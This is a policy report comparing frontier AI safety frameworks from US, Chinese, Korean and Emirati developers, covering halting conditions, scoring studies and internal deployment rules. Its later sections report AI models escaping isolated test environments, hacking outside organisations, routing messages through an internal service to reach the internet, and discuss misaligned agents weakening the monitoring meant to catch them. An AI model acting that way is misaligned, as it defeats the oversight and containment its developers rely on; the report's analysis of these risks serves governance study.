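# What Non-Western Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Leave Out That US Ones Contain

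## Which documents exist, and what counts as a missing provision

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will test those models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. These risks include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks on infrastructure, and models that their developers can no longer control. Companies choose their own titles for these frameworks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and the South Korean internet company Naver has an AI Safety Framework.

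Most safety frameworks come from American developers. The few from China, South Korea and the Gulf have a reputation for leaving out five provisions that American ones contain:

- halting conditions, the stated circumstances in which a developer will stop building a model or will not deploy it;
- rules for internal deployment, meaning use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems;
- criteria for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, sometimes while deceiving the developer;
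- tiers of weight security, which protects a model's parameters (its weights) against theft;
- external review, by people outside the company, of the model's safety or of the company's compliance with its own framework.

Whether the non-Western frameworks deserve that reputation depends on which documents exist and what counts as a missing provision.

### How a framework works

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes safety frameworks loosely, as documents on how companies "plan to manage risks as they build more capable models". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines them more narrowly, as a developer's advance commitments to safety measures that take effect once a model crosses a specified threshold of dangerous ability. The narrower definition is more useful because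 it makes explicit that what a company must do depends on what its model can do.

The developer begins with threat models, which describe plausible ways a model's capabilities could lead to catastrophe. From each one it derives a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its ordinary safeguards are no longer enough. It then tests its models against the threshold. These tests must draw out everything a model can do, a process called "elicitation", because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger weight security and stronger safeguards on use, such as filters on dangerous requests. If the developer cannot supply them, a halting condition applies.

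*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an American nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, includes excerpts showing how OpenAI ties safeguards to two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel agent without human involvement. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

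METR proposed frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR had three to review when it first surveyed them in August 2024, and twelve by December 2025.

### The Seoul commitments

Much of that growth followed from a promise. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, a copy in a database of AI policy texts, has the original list:

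- Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States;
- Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea;
- Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, from China;
- the technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute, from the United Arab Emirates;
- Cohere from Canada and Mistral AI from France.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained more signatories in February 2025. METR counts four late signatories in all, Magic and NVIDIA from the US and 01.AI and MiniMax from China, which brings the total to twenty.

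Each company agreed to publish a safety framework. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies had to explain how they would measure their models' risks, at what point a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and how they would stay below that point. If they could not, they were not to develop or deploy the model. The UK government highlighted in its press release that companies from China and the UAE had accepted this last condition. Z.ai and TII therefore both agreed in principle to a halting condition in 2024, but neither has published one of its own.

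METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of who has published a framework, shows that twelve signatories had one as of December 2025. Six had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, TII and Z.ai. METR listed two others separately, IBM because it had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung because its framework covers on-device AI (models that run on the phone or appliance itself).

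Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, all except IBM and Inflection. Of the seven signatories from China, South Korea and the UAE, two did (G42 and Naver), or three if Samsung's narrower document counts. None of the three Chinese signatories published anything. The largest difference between the two groups is therefore that most of the second group have no framework, which a comparison of wording can't capture.

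The Seoul commitments include no penalty for companies that break them. Bengio and colleagues note that most such initiatives are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law. California, for example, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026.

### The documents on each side

This report compares nine US frameworks with four non-Western documents. The US group includes Google DeepMind's framework because Google owns the company, although it is based in London. The non-Western group consists of two company frameworks of the same general kind as the US ones, a narrower one from Samsung, and a Chinese document that no company has to follow. Cohere and Mistral belong to neither group, but Cohere's framework is a useful reminder that a company can be non-American without being non-Western.

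| Developer | Country | Safety framework | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 (2026) |
| OpenAI | US | Preparedness Framework | 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | UK, US-owned | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Meta | US | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 (April 2026) |
| xAI | US | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 |
| Microsoft | US | Frontier Governance Framework | on METR's list, December 2025 |
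| Amazon | US | Frontier Model Safety Framework | on METR's list, December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | US | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | on METR's list, December 2025 |
| Magic | US | AGI Readiness Policy | on METR's list, December 2025 |
| G42 | UAE | Frontier AI Safety Framework | on METR's list, December 2025 |
| Naver | South Korea | AI Safety Framework | on METR's list, December 2025 |
| Samsung | South Korea | On-device AI Safety Framework | on METR's list, December 2025 |
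| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | China | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 |

A claim about what "US frameworks contain" can go out of date within a quarter, so the edition matters. METR's index, as of November 2026, lists five editions of Anthropic's policy from that year alone, beginning in February with version 3.0, which loosened the company's commitment to pause. Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework in April 2026 with a longer document under a new title. The other dates for the five largest American developers are current to June 2026 and come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a US-based nonprofit, grades AI companies on safety.

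Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote with legal duties in mind, so checking whether Anthropic has a given provision requires reading both that document and the Responsible Scaling Policy. The two differ even in their central term. Large-scale harm in the compliance framework begins at about fifty deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars of damage, while "catastrophic risk" in the Responsible Scaling Policy means far worse harm, on the scale of threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

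Samsung's framework covers models small enough to run on a consumer's device. A company that ships its model inside a phone has already given up most of the control over the weights that a weight-security tier is meant to protect. If the framework lacks such a tier, that would be weak evidence about how Samsung, or South Korean industry, views weight theft in general.

The Chinese document binds no company. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an exemplar for developers of general-purpose models to adopt. It sets "yellow line" thresholds for early warning and "red line" thresholds for unacceptable risk, and researchers have since published test results under it. If it contains a provision, Chinese researchers have worked that provision out in usable form,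 which counts against any claim that the idea is foreign to China. But the provision's presence doesn't show that a Chinese developer has committed to it.

### Developers with no framework

The remaining developers have published no safety framework. Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI and TII promised to publish one when they signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and DeepSeek never signed, so they have not broken a commitment by not publishing one.

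In the most recent systematic check, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. The Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had reported in December 2025 that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, but six months later the company still had no published framework. The Institute did not examine MiniMax, 01.AI or TII, so the last firm evidence for those three is METR's list of December 2025.

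No Chinese developer appears to have published a framework between June and early December 2026. This finding is less certain than the Institute's because it rests on the lack of any announcement, and a company could post one in Chinese without many people abroad noticing.

Several of these developers have signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. According to Zhang and colleagues, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed them in December 2024 under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. The signatories promised to assess safety before releasing a model, to keep testing it throughout its life, and to set up ways of handling vulnerabilities. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated text, which adds a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". Z.ai is also a signatory, according to the Future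 of Life Institute, which gave its graders the text for reference but did not treat it as any company's framework. That seems right, because every signatory makes the same general promises, and the text doesn't specify which test results would lead a given company, such as DeepSeek, to hold a model back.

A developer can act carefully without publishing a framework. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber ability but did not disclose the evaluations. Z.ai went further in August 2026, when it delayed the open release of the weights of its model GLM-5.3 and cited safety. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving that reason. Z.ai did roughly what a halting condition would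 have required, but it had no such condition, so outsiders have no text from which to predict whether it would do the same next time.

### Three kinds of absence

A company may therefore "lack" a provision because it has no framework, because its framework omits the provision, or because its framework words the provision so weakly that it commits the company to very little. Discussions of gaps between American and non-Western practice tend to conflate these cases, which leads to significant errors.

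DeepSeek has published no framework, so it has no security tiers for its weights, no halting conditions, no rules for internal deployment, no criteria for misalignment and no provision for external review. Counting these as five separate omissions would make it look as if DeepSeek had considered and rejected each one. Nor can anyone infer a developer's view of a particular risk from the absence of a framework.

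An omission from an existing document is better evidence. Naver wrote a framework, and METR found nothing in it on weight security, making Naver the only one of the twelve companies without that element. It makes sense to ask why Naver left it out, though the omission alone does not show the reason. Naver may have seen little danger of theft, thought its ordinary information security covered the matter, or considered its models too weak to be worth stealing.

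Weak wording is the hardest of the three to judge, and it is common in American frameworks. METR credits both OpenAI and xAI with capability thresholds. OpenAI says it does not deploy models above its High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. xAI describes thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". A simple tally counts the two companies equally, even though it would be hard to hold xAI to that phrase.

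For this reason a provision should count as absent only after someone has read the full text, in the original language where there is one, because summaries leave things out. A rule about internal use may be in a paragraph on security, where a search for "internal deployment" will not find it, and a company may have moved a provision into a second document, as Anthropic's two frameworks show. Translation can also change how binding a provision sounds. In Chinese technical standards the character 应 marks a requirement, the equivalent of "shall", but in looser prose translators often render it as "should". This can make the wording seem weaker than it is in Chinese, and the opposite mistake is just as easy to make.

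### What METR's count shows

METR's survey of December 2025 is the natural place to try these distinctions out. METR looked for nine elements in each of the twelve frameworks:

- capability thresholds;
- weight security;
- safeguards on deployment;
- conditions for halting deployment;
- conditions for halting development;
- full elicitation of a model's abilities in testing;
- a timetable for evaluations;
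- accountability;
- a process for updating the framework.

Each company's entries add up to a total out of nine. G42 has all nine, as do Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon has eight, Magic has seven, and xAI has six. Naver and NVIDIA have five each, and Cohere has the fewest, with four.

The non-Western frameworks do not appear to share a characteristic set of gaps, because G42 and Naver differ. G42 has the same elements as the fullest American documents, while Naver has only as many as the thinnest, though not the same ones. Naver and NVIDIA share only safeguards on deployment, accountability and updates, which all twelve companies have. Naver also has a timetable for evaluations and a condition for halting deployment, while NVIDIA instead has weight security and a condition for halting development.

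The count also omits much of what is in dispute. Of the five provisions with which this comparison began, only halting conditions and weight security have their own entries. External review is part of "accountability", an entry that every company has because METR defines it to include internal as well as external oversight. Internal deployment and misalignment have no entry. METR separately lists the threats that each company covers. G42, which has all nine entries, names only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Naver has fewer entries but names both misuse and loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down an AI system.

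A larger limitation is that METR recorded whether each element was present, not how strong it was. For several elements, it asked only whether the company had expressed an intention. That was sensible for a survey of what the documents have in common, but it means a document could reach a total of nine with either detailed commitments or weakly worded intentions.

### Scoring the wording

A December 2025 study partly fills this gap by scoring the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether the company has defined the most risk it will accept in each domain, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological weapons or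 a sum of economic damage for cyberattacks.

Companies could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% for no mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency across companies. The researchers read only the frameworks and ignored companies' reports on individual models, reasoning that these record what a company did once, not what it has committed to keep doing.

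The scores are low everywhere, with a median of 18% and a maximum of 34%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Developer | METR's elements, out of nine | Score for wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| **G42** | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
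| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| **Naver** | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The six companies with all nine of METR's elements score from 18% to 34%, so companies that include every element can still differ considerably in how much they commit to. Magic has two more elements than NVIDIA but a lower score.

G42 comes third, ahead of seven of the nine American companies. It does best on governance, scoring 38%, second only to Anthropic's 49%. The researchers disclose that their own organisation helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to discount these results somewhat. Even if the grading is done in good faith, a company will probably score well when its graders are the same people who advised it on what a good framework contains. METR, which had no part in the scoring, also found all nine elements in G42's document, so the evidence that the framework is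 broad does not come only from the researchers, though its third place might depend on their judgment.

Naver scores below every American company overall, but not under every heading. It gets 18% on governance, more than Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI or Magic. On treating risks, which includes information security and safeguards against misalignment, it gets 8%, level with Magic and above xAI's 5%. Its low total comes largely from the other two headings, identifying risks and analysing risks, where it gets 7% on each.

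"Strength" here means how fully and firmly a company committed itself on paper. The researchers did not judge whether its thresholds were in the right place, so a company could score well with a threshold set so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. They also did not check whether companies followed their frameworks. They scored the frameworks as they stood before the 2026 revisions, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the American scores in particular cover documents that some of the companies have since replaced.

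These rankings also depend on the method. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in the study, but AI Lab Watch, a tracker that includes safety research and other conduct beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A difference of a few points between two companies therefore means very little. The fourteen-point gap between G42 and Naver, which are both labelled "non-Western", is harder to attribute to the method.

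## Commitments to pause development or withhold a model

The non-Western company frameworks include halting conditions, according to METR's December 2025 count. G42 has them for both deployment and development, and Naver has one for deployment. Whether these are as strong as the American ones depends on the wording, and some of the American wording has become weaker since the count.

### How a halting condition works

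A complete halting condition specifies what triggers the halt, what safeguard the company must have in place, who has the authority to decide whether that safeguard is good enough, and what ends the halt. The trigger is usually a test result showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the safeguard is required for any model above that threshold. The halt normally ends when the person or committee responsible for that decision approves the safeguard.

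A complete halting condition specifies what triggers a halt, what standard the safeguards must meet before it ends, and who decides whether they meet it. For example, if a test shows that a model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, the company keeps the model from its customers until a specified committee decides that its filters withstand determined attempts to get round them. If any of these parts is missing, the company can evade the commitment. It need never begin the halt if the trigger is undefined, and it can end the halt as soon as waiting becomes inconvenient if there is no standard for the safeguards.

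Halting deployment keeps a finished model away from users, so they can't misuse it, for example to plan an attack. Halting development stops the training itself. METR says a company might need to do this because thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and because developers can catch some dangers, such as a model that deceives them, only during training. Halting development also hurts a company more than delaying a release, because the company may fall behind rivals that carry on rather than just lose some sales.

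Of the nine US developers, all except Magic and NVIDIA have a condition for halting deployment, and all except Amazon and xAI have one for halting development. Naver, like the much larger Amazon and xAI, has no condition for halting development. METR did not check Samsung's on-device framework for these conditions.

### What four American developers have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the plainest instruction to stop development. Besides barring deployment of models above High without sufficient safeguards, it requires the company to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", according to the text METR excerpts. Read literally, this halt ends once OpenAI has worked out what the safeguards should be, which is easier than having them in operation. The separate requirement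 for safeguards during development largely makes up for this weakness.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to deploy a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive can accept "any residual risks" and deploy the model anyway. The Future of Life Institute has asked OpenAI to remove this power.

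Google DeepMind states when a model may go ahead, but readers have to infer when it would be halted. Under version 3.0 of its framework, as excerpted by METR, a model that has reached a threshold for misuse is "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk for further development or deployment" if safeguards on use have reduced the risk to an appropriate level and the weights have the recommended security. The company can also proceed if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate, for example because it matches the security of comparable models or because the company believes that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The framework presents both grounds as examples, so Google DeepMind can add others.

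The firmest part of Google DeepMind's framework is procedural. The company does not release a model that has reached a threshold until "the appropriate governance function" has approved a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found it still unclear which body inside the company could stop a deployment independently of the executives. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026, so the exact wording may have changed.

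Meta used to have the most detailed procedure. Under the Frontier AI Framework that it replaced in April 2026, the instruction for a model at the High threshold was "Do not release". At the Critical threshold, Meta would pause development and try to reduce the risk to a moderate level. It would then investigate whether any other barriers would still prevent the model from causing a catastrophe. If so, Meta would add the new scenario to its framework and reassess the model, perhaps at a lower level. Otherwise, development would stay paused until the company found adequate safeguards.

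Meta's trigger was narrow, however. To count as Critical, a model had to "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe, which suggests that an ability already available elsewhere would not have counted. The old procedure also doesn't establish what Meta must do now, since the Future of Life Institute lists Meta among the companies that have weakened or abandoned a promise to pause.

Anthropic's promise depends on its competitors. The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic commits itself to delay in two situations, both of which concern only models that it calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the change. The two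 situations are:

- Anthropic has a clear lead, and no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of the same kind. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

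If even one careless competitor were close behind, Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it would not have a clear lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. Anthropic's stated reason for the new policy is that it expects something like this to happen.

The threshold for biological and chemical weapons does not require a delay either. Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now and expects them to be adequate, but does not guarantee that they will be. It also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the two situations. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent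 body that appoints some of the company's directors.

The other five American frameworks vary even more. Microsoft will pause development and deployment if it finds any risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, which is a broader trigger than a capability threshold. Magic will halt development if its models pass certain general benchmarks before it has tests for dangerous abilities ready. NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but does not define when a pause is necessary.

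xAI has the most exact trigger. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if its rate of dishonesty on a benchmark called MASK is below one in two. Anyone with the test results can check whether a model meets these limits. But a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass the second one, so an exact trigger can still be a very lenient one.

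### G42, Naver and the Shanghai lines

G42's clause is as direct as any of these. The company defines four levels of deployment safeguards and matches them to its capability thresholds. At the second level, even a determined user should not be able to extract weapons advice reliably. At the fourth, the safeguards should withstand concerted, state-supported attempts to bypass them. If G42 cannot reach the safeguard level a model needs, deployment "must be restricted". If it cannot reach the necessary security level, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused".

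This division is sensible because weak filters are mainly a danger once people can use the model, while weak security is a danger as soon as there are weights worth stealing. Neither halt depends on what G42's competitors do. Unlike Google DeepMind's clause, G42's does not let the company weigh benefits against risks.

The clause still has weaknesses. A company could "restrict" deployment by limiting a model to selected customers, without withholding it entirely. G42 describes its two capability thresholds loosely, as the points at which a model "could facilitate" biological or cyber threats. The clause also does not specify who decides. Overall, it is less detailed than Meta's old procedure but more explicit than Google DeepMind's, and it leaves G42 fewer ways to avoid a halt than Anthropic now has.

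Naver's wording is weaker. It says it "should only deploy AI systems if those safeguards have proven effective". This requires safeguards and implies that the halt ends once they work, but Naver does not define how effective they must be. Its next statement is harder to interpret. "In theory", it says, there may be special-purpose systems that need safety guardrails, and these "should not be deployed". Naver presumably means that it would withhold them until the guardrails were ready, because otherwise it would be ruling out every specialised system that needed any protection.

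Some of this softness may come from translation. The English version uses "must" for putting guardrails in place and "should" for deployment, but 해야 한다, a common Korean way of expressing obligation, can be translated as either. "Should" alone is therefore weak evidence that Naver meant to leave itself discretion. The lack of a trigger and a standard is stronger evidence, because translating the verb differently would not add either one.

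| Developer | What triggers a halt | What stops | Key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High threshold; Critical threshold | Deployment; development | "do not deploy"; "halt" |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | A threshold, if the company does not judge the risk acceptable | Both, by implication | "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" |
| Meta (until April 2026) | High threshold; Critical threshold | Release; development | "Do not release"; "we will stop" |
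| Anthropic (version 3.4) | A "highly capable" model, plus a clear lead or careful competitors | Both | "we will delay" |
| Microsoft | Any risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Both | "we will pause" |
| Amazon | Critical threshold without adequate safeguards | Deployment | "we will not deploy" |
| xAI | Test scores outside fixed limits | Deployment | "risk acceptance criteria" |
| Magic | Benchmarks passed before its tests are ready | Development | "we will halt" |
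| NVIDIA | Undefined | Development | "when necessary" |
| **G42** | Safeguards or security below the level a model needs | Deployment; development | "must be restricted"; "must be paused" |
| **Naver** | Safeguards not proven effective | Deployment | "should not be deployed" |

The framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets a yellow line and a red line for each type of risk, dividing models into three zones. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, the developer can deploy a model routinely and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, in the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. Above the red line, in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

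The Shanghai design's yellow and red lines are similar to OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds. A model that crosses the yellow line or reaches High needs more protection before wide release, and crossing the red line or reaching Critical can stop training. The Shanghai design also makes the early warning explicit, so a developer can prepare before it has to stop. Its main ambiguity is whether to suspend development or deployment, which OpenAI settles by giving each threshold its own consequence.

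When the laboratory's researchers tested leading models under this system in 2025, every model fell in the green or yellow zone, so no result called for a suspension. Chinese researchers have defined a condition for halting about as fully as their American counterparts have, but no Chinese developer has promised to follow it.

### How the American commitments weakened

Anthropic's promise to pause once applied regardless of what its competitors did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

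In version 2.2, the last edition before the change, Anthropic said it would delete a model's weights if it could not meet the security standard for that model, even with temporary measures. If the safeguards on use fell short, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. In the meantime, it would not train any comparably capable model.

Anthropic gave up this commitment on 24 February 2026 and described the reason as a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made little sense "if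 competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument has some force, but only if the competitors really are close and less careful, and Anthropic itself judges whether they are. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, a board member compared the old commitment to being tied to a mast. Odysseus had himself tied to one because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A promise to pause is likewise meant to hold when competitive pressure makes pausing unattractive, and Anthropic removed its promise when it began to expect that pressure.

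Anthropic instead commits mostly to explaining its decisions. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must state whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. If it considers industry-wide risk to be high and proceeds partly because other developers are doing so, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to press for regulation. Readers may learn more from these reports than from the old policy, but Anthropic can meet all of these requirements without pausing training.

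The Future of Life Institute also concluded in its July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally as they approach a red line, and that some now make a pause depend on their competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The Institute asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing, but it asks OpenAI and Meta for measurable thresholds and other changes.

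Several of these companies have endorsed a joint pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, they would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. This proposal is supposed to replace the companies' individual promises, but nobody has yet defined three of the four parts of a halting condition: what would trigger the pause, what would lift it and who would judge.

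These changes to American frameworks narrow the gap with non-Western ones. G42's clause is now firmer on paper than Anthropic's, but that does not show that G42 would be more willing to pause. A promise to pause is a small burden while a company's models are well below its thresholds, and Anthropic kept its own promise for more than two years before deciding that the burden might be too great.

### Pauses in practice

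Z.ai had no framework when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026. A developer of open-weight models can effectively halt deployment only before it releases the weights. METR notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer controls the weights, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Z.ai's delay therefore did halt deployment, but without a published standard, outsiders cannot judge whether two weeks was enough.

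OpenAI's pauses were larger, and its framework only partly accounts for them. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

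On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many other tasks involving Astra were also on hold until more secure computing environments were available. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

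Under the framework, reaching Critical triggers a halt to development, but OpenAI continued some training and evaluation of Astra under the new controls. That may have been consistent with the framework, since OpenAI had only found that Astra *might* be Critical, and it could argue that the new controls were the safeguards the text requires. Someone who read "halt further development" as an order to stop all training could reasonably disagree. Although this is the clearest of the American clauses, its meaning was still unclear the first time it mattered.

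Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic, by contrast, argued that its safety measures prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. That claim looks doubtful because TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic has admitted its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

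OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after a research model found a gap in the filters that were supposed to keep it off the internet and used it to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had validated its repairs and completed more adversarial testing. OpenAI planned to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training restarted on 1 October. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also withheld a model altogether around the same time.

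OpenAI's September pause had a clear trigger and a clear end, but the halting clause in its framework set neither. That clause depends on a model's capabilities, and OpenAI paused because of something a model had done. A framework built around capability thresholds can easily miss such an event. Among the American clauses, Microsoft's is broad enough to cover it because it applies to any risk the company cannot mitigate.

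The details of the September incident suggest that written commitments are useful, even though Z.ai paused without one and OpenAI paused for a reason its framework did not anticipate. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule for its monitoring staff. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is limited, but it specifies a trigger, a deadline and who is responsible for the decision.

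On 20 September OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and according to TechSpot the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours. Outsiders can calculate this only because OpenAI had published the deadline, and they can't make a similar calculation for GLM-5.3.

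Under an ordinary halting condition, a company keeps training until a test result requires it to stop. OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A lack of safety evidence would then be enough to stop training.

In November OpenAI said that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The company's own safety group can examine these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so the people judging the evidence still belong to the organisation that wants to proceed.

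A written commitment also lets outsiders see when a company weakens it. Anyone can compare version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy with version 3.0 and see which duties were removed, and critics did so within months. Z.ai's only comparable promise is its Seoul pledge, which depends on a risk limit that Z.ai has never published. If Z.ai released its next model without delay, nobody could show that it had broken the pledge.

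## Rules for models used inside the company

Most halting conditions apply when a company is about to release a model. By then its staff have usually been using the model, and it may have been writing the company's code. Rules for internal deployment cover this earlier period, when the model is not yet public but can already do damage.

### How an unreleased model can cause harm

Models can pose dangers before release even if nobody steals their weights. Employees may have access to versions that the public never gets, including "helpful-only" ones, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Developers also use their models for internal work, and a misaligned agent that edits the company's software and runs its experiments could weaken the monitoring that would otherwise catch it or interfere with the training of the next model. OpenAI similarly warns that a model good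 enough at hacking to get around isolation or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

An unreleased model is in some respects more dangerous than a released one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives three reasons, according to 日本時事新聞. A model in research has not completed the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers may run it on a larger scale than in a public release, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, a model also takes huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

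The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was mainly the work of a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. During an evaluation, the model wrote files to Artifactory, an internal service OpenAI used to fetch software components. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart passed messages through the service, which also gave them a route to the internet. Nobody had stolen the model and the public had no access to it, so a framework whose rules begin at release would not have applied.

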